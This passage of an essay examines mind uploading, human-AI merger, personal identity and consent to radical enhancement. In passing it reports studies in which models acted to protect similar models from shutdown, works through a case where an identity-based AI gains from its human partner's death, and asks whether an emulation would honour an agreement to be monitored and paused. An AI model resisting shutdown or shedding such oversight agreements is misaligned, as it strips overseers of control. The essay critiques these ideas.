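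Arguments of this form can mislead, because removing one grain of sand at a time eventually gets rid of a heap. Chalmers acknowledges that someone could say Dave dies by degrees. He answers that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so anyone who thinks Dave dies this way should worry that ordinary life gradually kills people too. A supporter of the brain-based theory can fairly respond that ordinary life replaces brain tissue with more brain tissue, while Dave ends up with none.

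Survival also seems to require that someone be conscious afterwards. Turner and Schneider warn that a chip might do the job of the tissue it replaced without producing any experience. Chalmers concludes that Dave would probably stay conscious throughout, because he finds both ways Dave could lose consciousness implausible. If Dave's consciousness vanished all at once, one tiny component would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, Dave might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colors looked as bright as ever, because his circuits would still produce the same words.

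His argument assumes perfect substitutes for neurons, which real chips might not be. Schneider therefore proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace tissue that supports some part of conscious experience and researchers ask the patient whether anything is missing. A reported loss would be evidence against the chip. A report that everything seems normal would be weaker evidence in the chip's favor, because a chip that copied the tissue's outputs well enough would lead to that report whether or not the experience was still there.

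Philosophers who think Dave survives still disagree about faster methods. Chalmers imagines speeding up the replacement from years to hours to seconds, and finds no obvious point at which it becomes fatal. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that there is no good reason to think a person survives gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the distinction by appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states directly produce its later ones. Gradual replacement can preserve this causation, but scan-and-copy interrupts it because the emulation is built from a recording.

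Chalmers says that if his biological brain became too slow for the world around him, he would be happy to upload gradually but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He also reports a widespread view that destructive scanning may be possible before gradual uploading.

### What matters in survival

Parfit thought that people give identity too much importance. He imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, where it carries on his memories and character. The man can't be identical to both people, since they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be him. So, strictly speaking, he no longer exists. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived through the operation, and it would be odd to say that he died because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity,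 which he called relation R, are what matter, rather than identity.

Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity requires an unbroken chain of strong connectedness. Parfit suggested a rough standard: connectedness is strong if, over any day, at least half as many links hold as over a day in an ordinary person's life.

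This explains why the speed of an enhancement could matter. Suppose a large gain in intelligence leaves a woman with only 20% of her present links, because she now finds her old plans foolish, her old beliefs naive and her old friends dull. If this happens overnight, it breaks the chain. If the same change takes 40 years, she keeps about 96% of her links each year:

0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20

No single day comes close to breaking the chain. She also has time to change her mind for reasons she can follow, so her new beliefs can develop from her old ones. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of her cognitive system if each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. A gain in ability does not by itself break the chain. A woman who woke up able to multiply ten-digit numbers in her head but was otherwise the same would keep nearly all the links to her earlier self.

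Making the change gradually preserves continuity but not connectedness. After 40 years, the woman has as little in common with the person who signed up as she would have had if the change had happened overnight. Continuity may be enough if she only wanted to survive, but if she hoped to keep her particular plans and attachments, she has lost most of them at either speed.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) raises another problem with relying on Parfit, whose view makes it possible to survive uploading but also weakens the reason for wanting to survive. This is awkward for someone who uploads to live forever, but less of a problem for a volunteer who wants to make AI safe, because she cares mainly about what the emulation will do.

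### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", or admitting that nobody knows whether radical enhancements would extend a life or end it. Asking the emulation wouldn't help, since it would remember the volunteer's life and probably believe it was her even if she had died. They want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity along with the medical risks, and they suggest counseling of the kind many hospitals require before genetic tests. They also advise people not to replace brain tissue. Biological treatments, or AI components that work alongside an intact brain, are safer because they can preserve both the brain and the person's psychology.

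This is good advice for a healthy customer, although it rules out some of the most powerful methods. It is less persuasive for someone about to die. IEET's *Can we upload our minds?*, an essay from a technology-ethics institute, treats uploading as a gamble on which theory is true. Its author wouldn't bet on surviving, but thinks a dying person has nothing to lose. Altman seems to have made a similar bet. Torres (2026) reports in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that he has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

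The gamble is easy to write down. Let q be the probability that the volunteer survives the upload, U the value to her of life as an emulation, and L the value of the ordinary life she would give up. If death counts as 0, she should upload only if

qU > L

A healthy woman who thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving as an emulation should refuse unless that life would be more than twice as good as the one she would lose. A dying patient has little life left to lose, so almost any chance of surviving is enough if life as an emulation would be worth living. But an emulation that woke up damaged, or under the control of somebody cruel, might be worse off than dead, so the procedure is a risk even for a dying patient.

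### When two minds become one

A full merger differs from uploading because it combines two minds, one of which was never human. Danaher and Nyholm (2021), in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?*, ask whether people should merge minds at all. *When Two Become One* (2024) looks at pairs of people with linked brains, from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds. In a loosely connected pair, a woman might feel warmth in her palm whenever her partner pictured holding her hand. In a full merger, no thought would belong to only one of them. The potential harms include loss of identity, loss of mental privacy and psychological domination of one partner by the other.

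Mergers could also differ in what the two minds share. The minds might pool their memories, reason together about a problem or act on a single set of aims, and they could do one of these without the others. Two people who felt each other's pain could still vote for different parties. Alignment depends on the aims, and sharing memories or reasoning doesn't guarantee that the aims will match.

In a 1971 article, Parfit considered what would happen to the aims of two people who fused. Compatible aims could both survive, so someone who loved Palladio's buildings and someone who loved Giotto's paintings would become a person who loved both. Opposed aims of equal strength would cancel out, so a loyal Labour voter and a loyal Conservative would become a floating voter. If one aim was stronger, it would survive in a weaker form. This might be tolerable for two humans with similar values. But suppose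 a woman wants to keep a valley for its farmers and an AI system wants, more strongly, to fill it with computers. The merged mind would still want to fill the valley with computers, though a little less strongly than the AI system did.

A person can be in charge without doing the thinking, as a company's directors are. So a better test of which part of a merged being is the agent is whose change of mind would change what the pair does, not which part does most of the thinking. Suppose the machine part does 99% of the thinking. If the person turns against a plan and the pair drops it as a result, she still has some control. If the pair goes ahead anyway, or the machine part adjusts her until she agrees, then the machine is the agent and she has no control. She may not notice this if the machine's ideas feel like her own.

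On some psychological theories, this would also threaten her survival. On narrative views, memory alone isn't enough, and a person also needs a story that connects the events of her life. Turner and Schneider ask, without settling the question, whether devices that record people's lives and arrange the pictures into a story might weaken this kind of identity, since people would do less of the interpreting themselves. The question would be much more serious if a machine part did nearly all of a woman's interpreting for her.

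On a simpler psychological theory, her survival depends on how much of her carries over, so she could survive a merger completely and still have almost no influence. All her memories and commitments might carry over into a mind in which they made up a thousandth of the whole. Her survival would then do little to make the result safe, because safety depends on how much of the merged mind's behavior comes from her.

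### Surviving and keeping one's values

A person can outlive her values, and her values can outlive her, so a procedure has four possible outcomes. Take a researcher who volunteers because she wants to protect people from dangerous AI:

- She survives with her values. A treatment makes her quicker, and she goes back to the same work for the same reasons.
- She survives without her values. The treatment leaves her body and memories intact, and she recognizes her children, but she no longer minds whether strangers live or die.
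- She dies, but her values persist. On the brain-based theory, this would be the result of a perfect emulation made by a destructive scan. The emulation would continue her work for her reasons.
- She dies and her values are lost. Technicians destroy her brain to make an emulation, then adjust it until it is brilliant at mathematics. It answers to her name but cares only about proofs.

The theories disagree about some of these cases. If a person's deepest values are part of what makes her who she is, then losing all of them might itself be a way of ceasing to exist. (Psychologists have run experiments on which changes ordinary people see this way.)

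The safety strategy requires the researcher's values to survive, but not the researcher herself. She would prefer to survive too. She could still rationally accept death if an emulation would carry on her work, since people sometimes give their lives for a cause. But she would have to know that she might be agreeing to die. If Parfit is right, she would lose less than she feared.

A volunteer who survived with different values might be healthy and pleased with the result, but she would be useless or dangerous as a guardian of human values.

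The interests of people who want enhancement for the sake of safety may also conflict with those of their volunteers. If a destructive scan were cheaper than gradual replacement and preserved values equally well, the people running the programme would have no safety reason to pay for the slower method, and only the volunteers would bear the extra risk of death. Volunteers should therefore get advice about whether they would survive from someone other than the people running the programme.

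Identity could still affect safety indirectly. Suppose the researcher agrees before the scan that her colleagues may monitor and pause the emulation. If the emulation thinks it is her, it may feel bound by the agreement, as people usually do by their own promises. If it decides that she died in the scanner, it may see the agreement as a promise someone else made on its behalf.

### Whether merger would end humanity

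Altman presents merger as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence. Torres replies that uploaded people would be a new species of "digital posthumans", too different from us to count as human. They would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories and personality traits until they became a single hive mind. On this view, humanity would not survive if everybody uploaded.

This is true if "humanity" means the biological species. But it doesn't follow that anybody died or that human values disappeared. On a psychological theory, each person might survive as a member of the new species. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that becoming posthuman could be very good for people who exist now. Someone who values the human species itself would still regard universal uploading as a great loss, even if nobody died.

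The hive mind would strengthen Torres's case, because people who had blended completely would no longer exist as separate persons. But uploading doesn't require a hive mind. Emulations could run on separate computers and keep their memories private. Whether they blended would depend on what they wanted and on who controlled the computers.

Torres also expects the tech billionaires who control the technology to keep almost everyone else from using it. This fear is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that merger itself would end humanity. If only a few people merged, nearly everyone would still be human. The danger would come from how the few treated the rest, which would depend on their power and values rather than their species.

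### Whether an AI system would protect part of itself

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, makes a more hopeful claim, which is that shared identity could give an AI system a reason to protect humans. Hendrycks starts from Parfit's idea that what matters in identity comes in degrees. An "eigenist" agent cares about others to the extent that they carry its own pattern of memories, values and relationships. It multiplies each individual's wellbeing, w, by that individual's connectedness to the agent, c, and adds up the results:

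S = Σ c × w

If an AI system had years of private history with a particular woman, she would carry part of its pattern, so in protecting her it would partly be preserving itself. Hendrycks calls deliberately building such ties "identity engineering". An assistant that remembered its user and kept their history private would be enough, without any surgery. Hendrycks considers it dangerous for one model to serve hundreds of millions of people in the same generic way, because the model could destroy any of them without losing any part of itself.

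The formula applies only to a system that already cares about whatever carries its pattern. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AI systems will come to care in this way. He cites studies in which models had increasingly coherent preferences and acted to protect similar models from shutdown. But a tendency to protect other AI models gives humans little reassurance. If developers have to train the right kind of concern into the system, they still face the original alignment problem.

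Even a system that followed the formula might not protect her. Hendrycks doesn't want identical copies to count many times over, so the credit for each piece of information is divided among everyone who holds it. Suppose the history that an AI system shares with the woman makes up 20% of its pattern and both of them remember it. Each gets half the credit for it, or 0.1, and the system alone holds the other 80%. If the system's wellbeing is 8 and hers is 6, its score is

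0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8

If she dies, the system becomes the only holder of their history, and its score rises to

1.0 × 8 = 8

By this calculation, the system gains when a partner less happy than itself dies. The numbers are invented, but Hendrycks uses the same redistribution of credit to show that adding barely happy strangers lowers a flourishing community's score.

The woman would be safer if she carried something the system hadn't recorded, if the system would be miserable without her, or if it needed her as a backup in case its hardware failed. But if the assistant remembers everything she tells it, she carries less that it doesn't. Copying the assistant also makes her count for less. If 100 copies all held the shared history, her connectedness would fall from 0.1 to 0.2/101, or about 0.002.

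Hendrycks offers other protections. An optional version of the formula gives extra weight to individuals who can't be replaced. AI systems with close ties to other people would have a reason to resist an attack on humanity, and a system that discarded its partner would lose the trust of other systems. These might help, but the last two depend on other AI systems being both well disposed and strong enough to matter.

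If the bond did hold, it would mainly protect one person. Hendrycks estimates, partly from "informed guesses", that a typical person's connectedness is 0.093 to a spouse and about 0.007 to all the strangers on Earth combined. An agent that followed only these figures would rather let every stranger lose a given amount of wellbeing than let its partner lose the same amount. Hendrycks argues that such an agent would still have strong reasons not to harm strangers, because it benefits from living in a society that punishes cruelty. Those reasons weaken as the agent grows more powerful and harder to punish. And if an AI system's partner were a dictator, their shared history would give the system a reason to protect him.

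## Consent under pressure, without an exit, and on behalf of others

Even if a volunteer can't rationally choose a mind she can't imagine, she may still be able to validly consent to it. Consent gives other people permission to go ahead, which is what separates surgery from assault. People validly consent to things they can't picture, such as marriage, and to some obviously bad bets. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, mentions a drunk man who stakes his life savings on one spin of a roulette wheel. The bet is foolish, but his consent is valid, so the casino may keep the money.

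Valid consent requires more understanding in medicine than in a casino. Doctors know far more than their patients and have a duty to look after them, so a patient has to understand the facts that are material to her decision, such as a risk of infertility, but not details like the width of a needle. Medical ethicists disagree about whether she can understand enough when the treatment might change what she cares about. Much of this debate is about psychedelic therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin alongside psychotherapy.

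### What patients can agree to

There is some evidence that psychedelics change people's beliefs. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Among the 122 people compared over six months, belief in a purely physical world had weakened. The survey had no control group, but the paper also reports a trial that randomly assigned patients with depression to psilocybin therapy (30 patients) or escitalopram, a standard antidepressant (29). Beliefs shifted only in the psilocybin group, though the difference between the groups was barely significant on a lenient one-sided test, and other research has found little change in such beliefs. In the survey, people who felt more emotionally in step with others at the ceremony tended to shift more, so a volunteer for enhancement might want to choose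 carefully who is with her during the change.

Jacobs also cites evidence about changes in people's values, as well as in their beliefs about whether minds are physical. In a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse. In another study, researchers interviewed smokers who had taken psilocybin to help them quit. The smokers had averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit seven times on average, yet those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the treatment's least important effects.

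Ethicists have proposed extra safeguards because of findings like these. Smith and Sisti would warn patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, or may become more spiritual. Smith and Appelbaum would have patients talk with former patients. A policy paper from the European Psychiatric Association, *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, calls enhanced consent methods crucial. But *Psilocybin and ayahuasca in treatment-resistant depression*, a review of the clinical evidence, questions whether someone who has never taken a psychedelic can give adequate consent to losing her sense of self.

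Jacobs answers by separating two purposes of informed consent. The first is to stop doctors from doing things to patients without permission, and Jacobs thinks that patients who have had the extra preparation understand enough to give that permission. The second is to help patients choose the treatment that best fits their values. Jacobs thinks this is impossible when the treatment may change those values in ways a patient can't grasp beforehand.

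In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) argues that some patients can do both. A severely depressed patient knows she wants to escape her condition and can look at how other patients did, so she doesn't need to imagine the drug's effects. In one pooled analysis, 57% responded to the treatment and 45% went into remission. At two research centers, fewer than 1% of participants had negative symptoms afterwards. Villiger applies this argument only to the kinds of patients and settings that researchers have studied, and doubts that it covers most smokers, whose lives may not be bad enough to justify the risk.

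Villiger's argument works for relief from depression, but the figures are weaker evidence about values. A patient who became less kind but felt fine would not count as having negative symptoms. The 18% who said their values had improved were also judging by their new values.

Healthy volunteers for radical enhancement are usually not trying to escape an illness, and the first ones have no earlier results to consult. They could still give permission in Jacobs's first sense, which would keep the procedure from being an assault. But research ethics committees also reject studies with unreasonable risks, however many people would sign up. Ethicists can list the effects of psychedelics because many people have taken them, but the first person to merge with AI could honestly be told only that she might change in ways nobody can list, and might stop caring about whatever made her sign.

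### "Merge or be left behind"

Consent also has to be voluntary, but it can be voluntary even when a person has no good alternative. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to it, unlike someone handing a wallet to an armed robber. A common test for the difference is whether refusing would leave the person worse off than they had a right to be. The robber's victim had a right to keep both his wallet and his life, but the surgeon did not cause the patient's illness and is offering to treat it. The surgeon could still exploit her by charging an outrageous price.

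Ordinary competition is usually closer to the surgeon's case. Jacobs notes that two supermarket chains control about 70% of Australia's food market, so either can get a lower price from a supplier by threatening not to renew its contract. The supplier's agreement may not be fully voluntary, but it is still valid. But Jacobs adds that consent standards are higher in medicine than in commerce, and a brain implant should have to meet the medical standard.

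The offer is more suspicious when the seller helped create the danger. OpenAI builds some of the most capable AI systems and has also invested in Merge Labs. If AI companies are entitled to build systems that make unenhanced people obsolete, then selling those people an implant is hard bargaining. But if the companies wrongly endanger everyone by building these systems, they are like a man who sets fire to a house and sells ladders to the people trapped inside. Those people should probably buy a ladder, but their agreement to the price doesn't excuse him.

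Pressure to merge can also arise without anyone intending it or making a threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that let AI systems make decisions. People might eventually need AI to take part in some parts of culture, just as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Anyone who refused to merge could then be at a serious disadvantage.

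But the same competition would threaten merged people, since employers might do even better with the AI system alone. A company that promises a worker that merging will secure her job may therefore be misleading her, and a false promise can invalidate consent just as a threat can.

Suppose the promise is true, and a worker values her possible futures as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Most colleagues stay as they are | Most colleagues merge |
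|---|---|---|
| She stays as she is | 10 | 3 |
| She merges | 12 | 6 |

She does better by merging, whatever her colleagues do. If they all value the outcomes as she does, they will all merge and end up with 6, although they would all have preferred the 10 they started with. Each of them may have given valid consent, but their signatures don't show that they wanted this result, and a company couldn't cite them as proof of public support for merger. A rule against merging could make all of them better off, much as a ban on doping can help athletes who would take drugs only to keep up.

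### Employees, soldiers and rival states

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to UNESCO, it prohibits both implicit and explicit coercion to use devices or procedures that act on the nervous system. Workplace use must be strictly voluntary, and workers must opt in and be free to opt out at any time. The recommendation treats enhancement as something for states to regulate, and asks them to ensure their rules don't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. But it is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out.

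An employer who promoted only staff with implants would go against these rules even if nobody were required to get an implant. The rules do less for a freelance translator whose clients leave her for a faster, enhanced competitor. She has no employer to complain about, and her clients are free to hire anyone they like. To protect her, a state would have to restrict the enhancement itself or support people who refuse it.

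Soldiers are under more direct pressure because their superiors can punish them for disobeying. A soldier who gets an implant under orders hasn't consented to it. Even a request is hard to refuse if it comes from the officer who decides on her promotion. Someone outside the chain of command should ask her instead and keep her answer from her commanders. The enemy's strength doesn't by itself invalidate her consent, any more than an invasion invalidates the choice of people who enlist to resist it. A government that conscripted people for enhancement couldn't claim that they had agreed, though it might claim that the emergency justified conscripting them.

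A government can consent to a treaty, but it cannot consent to brain surgery on behalf of its citizens. Under international law, a treaty is void if a country accepted it under threat of invasion. A rival's success does not count as a threat in the same way. A country that enhances its researchers because another country has done so is under pressure, but it is still making its own decision. The danger is that each government will justify its programme by pointing to the other's.

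### Can a model settle it?

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a mathematical model to ask which enhancement people should choose to keep up with AI. The options are a brain-machine interface, a brain organoid (a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and a hybrid of the two. Kitamura assumes that any of them could add unlimited processing capacity, given good enough technology, so the choice depends on two risks:

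- "Identity risk" is the danger that the user's sense of self will change. Kitamura assumes that it rises with the size of the organoid and is zero without one.
- "Consent authenticity risk" is the danger that the machine will influence the user's decisions so much that her consent is no longer her own. Kitamura assumes that any processing which directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain.

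With an interface alone, the second assumption means that the user's ability to consent is limited by her own brain, however powerful the machine is. An organoid counts as part of her brain, so it raises this limit but adds identity risk. The hybrid gets part of its extra capacity from a machine and therefore needs a smaller organoid. If ΔΦ is the capacity that an organoid would have to add on its own, and the hybrid adds the same amount through an organoid (Δφ) and a machine (Δφ′), then

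ΔΦ = Δφ + Δφ′, so Δφ < ΔΦ

Kitamura then assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. At first, people need no enhancement. Later, any of the three options is enough. Once the interface reaches its consent limit, only the organoid and the hybrid can keep up, and Kitamura recommends the hybrid because its identity risk is lower.

Most of this result comes from the assumptions. Kitamura assumes that identity risk depends only on the size of the organoid, so the interface carries none, although a machine that took over much of a person's thinking might well change who she was. The organoid also counts as part of the user when she consents, but as a threat to her identity when it grows. These roles conflict, because if a large organoid turned her into someone else, any consent it helped to give would not be hers.

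The hybrid's advantage may also be temporary. Suppose 40% of its added capacity comes from the organoid. When the user needs 100 extra units, the organoid must supply only 40. But if AI's growth later raises her need to 400, the organoid must supply 160, which is more than the 100 an organoid-only user needed at the start. Kitamura also concludes that the hybrid's capacity for consent is unlimited because it increases with the amount of brain tissue. This doesn't follow, since something can keep increasing without passing a limit, as 1 − 1/x rises with x but never reaches 1.

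A larger problem is that the validity of consent can't be measured by how much information a person can process. A woman of ordinary intelligence can consent to an operation she could never perform, and being a genius doesn't make consent given at gunpoint valid. Kitamura assumes that people will enhance themselves just enough to compete with AI, but doesn't examine whether the pressure to compete makes their consent less voluntary. A model can show what follows from a definition of valid consent, but people would still have to argue about whether the definition was right.

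### When leaving is no longer possible

Participants in medical research can normally withdraw at any time without penalty, both because it is still their body and because they learn things during a study that they couldn't have known when they signed. The right to withdraw partly makes up for what they didn't know. This matters even more for a transformative procedure, because the volunteer finds out what she agreed to only after it has begun.

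This works best when the change is slow. Villiger points out that someone in ordinary psychotherapy can reconsider after every stage, whereas a single psychedelic session can change a person before she can reconsider. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a systematic review, adds that during the session, the drug's strong effects make it harder to assess whether a patient can make decisions.

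A volunteer could stop some enhancements but not reverse them. A surgeon may be able to remove an implant that only reads signals, but nobody could easily restore millions of edited brain cells. Removing other devices might severely harm the volunteer. Suppose that after ten years an implant stores many of a woman's memories and does much of her planning. She would still have the right to have it removed, but agreeing to the removal would be like agreeing to brain damage.

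She would also depend on whoever maintained it. If the company doubled its fee, her agreement to pay would be more like the robbery victim's than an ordinary customer's. Some patients have already lost brain implants they wanted to keep. A company that wants valid consent to such a device should therefore guarantee maintenance for life, with money set aside in case it goes bankrupt. Before users come to depend on the device, the company should also show that it can safely remove it.

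The changed person may not want to withdraw. The right to withdraw protects volunteers only if they can still regret the change, and the change may remove that ability. Her satisfaction doesn't prove that her original consent was good, since the procedure may have caused her satisfaction. But she is a competent adult and the brain is hers, so nobody may force her to have the device removed just because her earlier self would have been horrified.

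### Binding oneself in advance

A volunteer who worries about this could try to bind herself beforehand. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be released. Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a "Ulysses contract." For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might authorize her doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses at the time.

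There are good reasons to respect her earlier decision. She has been through manic episodes and knows what they do to her. The episode will impair her judgment, it will pass, and she can then say whether her doctors did the right thing. None of these reasons clearly applies to radical enhancement. The volunteer hasn't been through it, the change may be permanent, and her judgment may be better afterwards. A contract that let technicians reverse the procedure against her will would give a less informed person power over the body of a more informed one.

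Still, what she agreed to earlier can limit what others give her. Suppose she agrees to control important computer systems only while independent reviewers approve, and to lose access automatically after six months unless they renew it. If she later objects, others can enforce the agreement by withholding a power she was never entitled to, without having to operate on her. Countries similarly limit how long a president may serve, however good the president's reasons for staying.

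She could also arrange for the enhancement itself to stop. A device might switch off after 30 days, so that she had to decide without it whether to continue, but with some memory of the experience. This arrangement would work only if the device left no lasting changes and she hadn't come to depend on it. She might also remember those 30 days as so wonderful that she no longer trusted her doubts.

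Advance directives raise a similar problem for people who lose the ability to decide. A woman with early dementia might ask technicians to upload her by destructively scanning her brain once she no longer recognizes her family. By then she might be content and resist the scan. Her earlier wishes would deserve weight because she could no longer form an opinion about uploading. But the scan would be irreversible and might simply kill her, so her resistance should be enough to stop it.

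### Children who never agreed

Embryos can't consent to having their genes edited. But parents already make decisions about vaccines and schools for children who can't consent, so the lack of consent alone doesn't make genetic enhancement wrong. The usual standard is whether a decision serves the child's interests. A parent who edits out a fatal disease does so for the child's benefit, but one who accepts a risk of mental illness for the child in the hope of producing a great alignment researcher is taking that risk largely for other people.

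Choosing among embryos is different from editing one. An edited embryo could have become a child without the edit, so if the edit harms that child, the child has a clear complaint. With selection, the child would never have existed if the parents had chosen a different embryo, so it is hard to say that the choice made the child worse off unless the child's life isn't worth living. The parents could still have been reckless, for example by choosing genes that nobody had ever seen combined in one person.

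Why someone creates a child also matters. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, which is about artificial minds, Bradley and Saad (2025) object to creating someone for instrumental reasons, without any plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. Their objection would also apply to a government that had a thousand very intelligent children created to work on AI safety, but not to parents who want a child and also hope that she will be brilliant.

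These children could at least decide for themselves whether to do the work. Once they grew up, they could refuse to work on alignment and become violinists instead, and the people who paid for the programme would have no right to object. Its planners would therefore have to assume that some would refuse. They should also avoid raising the children to believe that the world will end if they refuse.

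UNESCO's recommendation says states should not allow neurotechnology to be used to improve the performance of children with full health and cognitive function. This would rule out giving a healthy ten-year-old an implant to make her better at mathematics. But the recommendation defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system. That doesn't obviously include embryo selection, which happens before the embryo has a nervous system.

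### Copies who remember agreeing

Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. The volunteers consented to the scans but couldn't consent for Emma. Her mind needs the equivalent of several million years of processing to reach states like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million to think coherently. Engineers then deceive her to test her, erase her memories, and alter her until she wants what they want.

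Asking Emma for permission wouldn't solve this. She can't consent to the process that gives her the ability to consent, because she doesn't exist as a coherent person until it is well under way. Her later consent wouldn't be informed, since the safety tests depend on deceiving her. The engineers also shape her values, so if she says yes, it may be because of the values they gave her. And because she keeps changing, her permission at one stage doesn't guarantee that she still agrees at the next.

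An accurate emulation of one volunteer would avoid the first problem, since it would wake up remembering that it had agreed. But suppose she agrees to have 100 copies of herself work on a task for a week, after which technicians will delete them. She goes home, while each copy remembers signing but now faces deletion itself. The volunteer might say that she expected to wake up as any of them and accepted the risk on her own behalf. Whether that makes sense depends on disputed theories of identity, and a copy that is begging to live shouldn't have to wait until those disputes are settled.

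It would be safer to ask every copy for its consent when it wakes up and let it refuse. If refusing meant deletion, its agreement would be no more valid than the robbery victim's. The programme would therefore have to keep running every copy that refused, for as long as that copy wanted to live. Emulations are attractive partly because copying them takes few resources, but if each copy has the same rights as the original person, making one is a serious commitment.

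A company might object that if it takes this much care, a less scrupulous rival will win. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they all fear. They don't think this settles the matter, because a company that held back alone might lose. But it does suggest that companies that raise this objection should also be trying to negotiate a common rule.

### Permission from everyone else

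A small group of merged people could endanger the rest of humanity, and even perfect consent from every member would cover only the risk to themselves. But nobody could get permission from all eight billion people, and if everyone had a veto, nobody could build a dam or drive a car. Societies usually handle shared risks through public rules and compensate people who get hurt, but compensation is no help if the harm is human extinction.

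Suppose an enhancement programme would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but add a 1% chance that the enhanced people themselves caused one. If these risks add up, the total falls to 9%, and everyone is safer on average. People might reasonably approve the programme. But they might reject the estimates, or ask why the people who create the new risk should become more powerful. The people running the programme shouldn't answer these questions on everyone else's behalf.

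A legitimate public decision could authorize a programme to impose such a risk, much as parliaments authorize nuclear power stations. The programme would need that decision even if every volunteer consented, and it would also need each volunteer's own consent, because a majority has no right to vote to operate on someone's brain.

It isn't clear who should make the public decision. The risk would be worldwide, and voters in one country couldn't consent for people in the others. UNESCO's negotiations show that nearly every government can agree on principles, but they took two years and produced a document that nobody can enforce. Emulations would also complicate elections, because one person could win by making ten million copies of themselves if each copy had a vote, while denying copies the vote could leave millions of people with no say in their government.

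The public would also need a way to reverse its decision. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. If enhanced people and AI systems supplied all of these, ordinary citizens could vote to end the programme but might be unable to enforce the vote. Before the programme began, they would have to secure a practical and lasting means of stopping it, such as control over its electricity and computers.

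## What experiments and surveys show about foreseeing and accepting change

The arguments about consent rely on assumptions about people, including how well they foresee changes in themselves and which changes they would mind. Psychologists have tested some of these assumptions, but nobody has tested them on people going through radical enhancement or merger. The evidence comes instead from studies of ordinary aging, hypothetical pills and software that helps people write.

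### Expecting to stay the same

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, nearly all of them visitors to the website of a French television show about happiness. Some predicted how they would describe themselves in ten years, and others recalled how they would have described themselves ten years earlier. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions about their thirties with 40-year-olds' memories of theirs.

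At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. This was true of personality (7,519 people), of preferences such as a favorite food or best friend (7,130), and of the importance of ten basic values such as security and success (2,717). The gap was widest for values, with a standardized coefficient of 0.46, compared with 0.19 for preferences and 0.14 for personality. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago.

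Quoidbach and his co-authors suggest that people may like themselves too much to expect to change, or may find change hard to imagine and conclude that it is unlikely. If the second explanation is right, people would be especially prone to underestimate how much radical enhancement could change their values, because the values it might produce are the hardest to imagine.

An early criticism, from Jarrett (2013) in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, was that the study relied on memory rather than data on actual change. The original paper partly addressed this with data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Their two results had an agreement of 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between current and remembered personality, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. People therefore seemed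 to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, the two groups took different tests, and there was no similar check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more technical objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points in the next ten years, but he has no idea in which direction. His best forecast of his future score is

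½ × 35 + ½ × 65 = 50

The researchers would record that he predicted no change, although he expects to change by 15 points. According to the same post, readers reanalyzed the data and found that the illusion largely disappeared, though they could run the test on only some of it. The preference questions have a similar problem. If everyone has a 40% chance of changing best friends, everyone should predict keeping the one they have, and 40% will be wrong.

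One follow-up avoids this objection by simply asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. They still predicted less change than older people remembered, but this result again depends on memory.

Ellenberg's point also matters for consent. A volunteer might rate her concern for strangers at 50 and predict 50 after the procedure. That could be her best single guess even if she thought she might end up at 20 or 80. Researchers should ask her for a range, because everybody else needs to know the chance that she ends up at 20.

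### Following the same people over time

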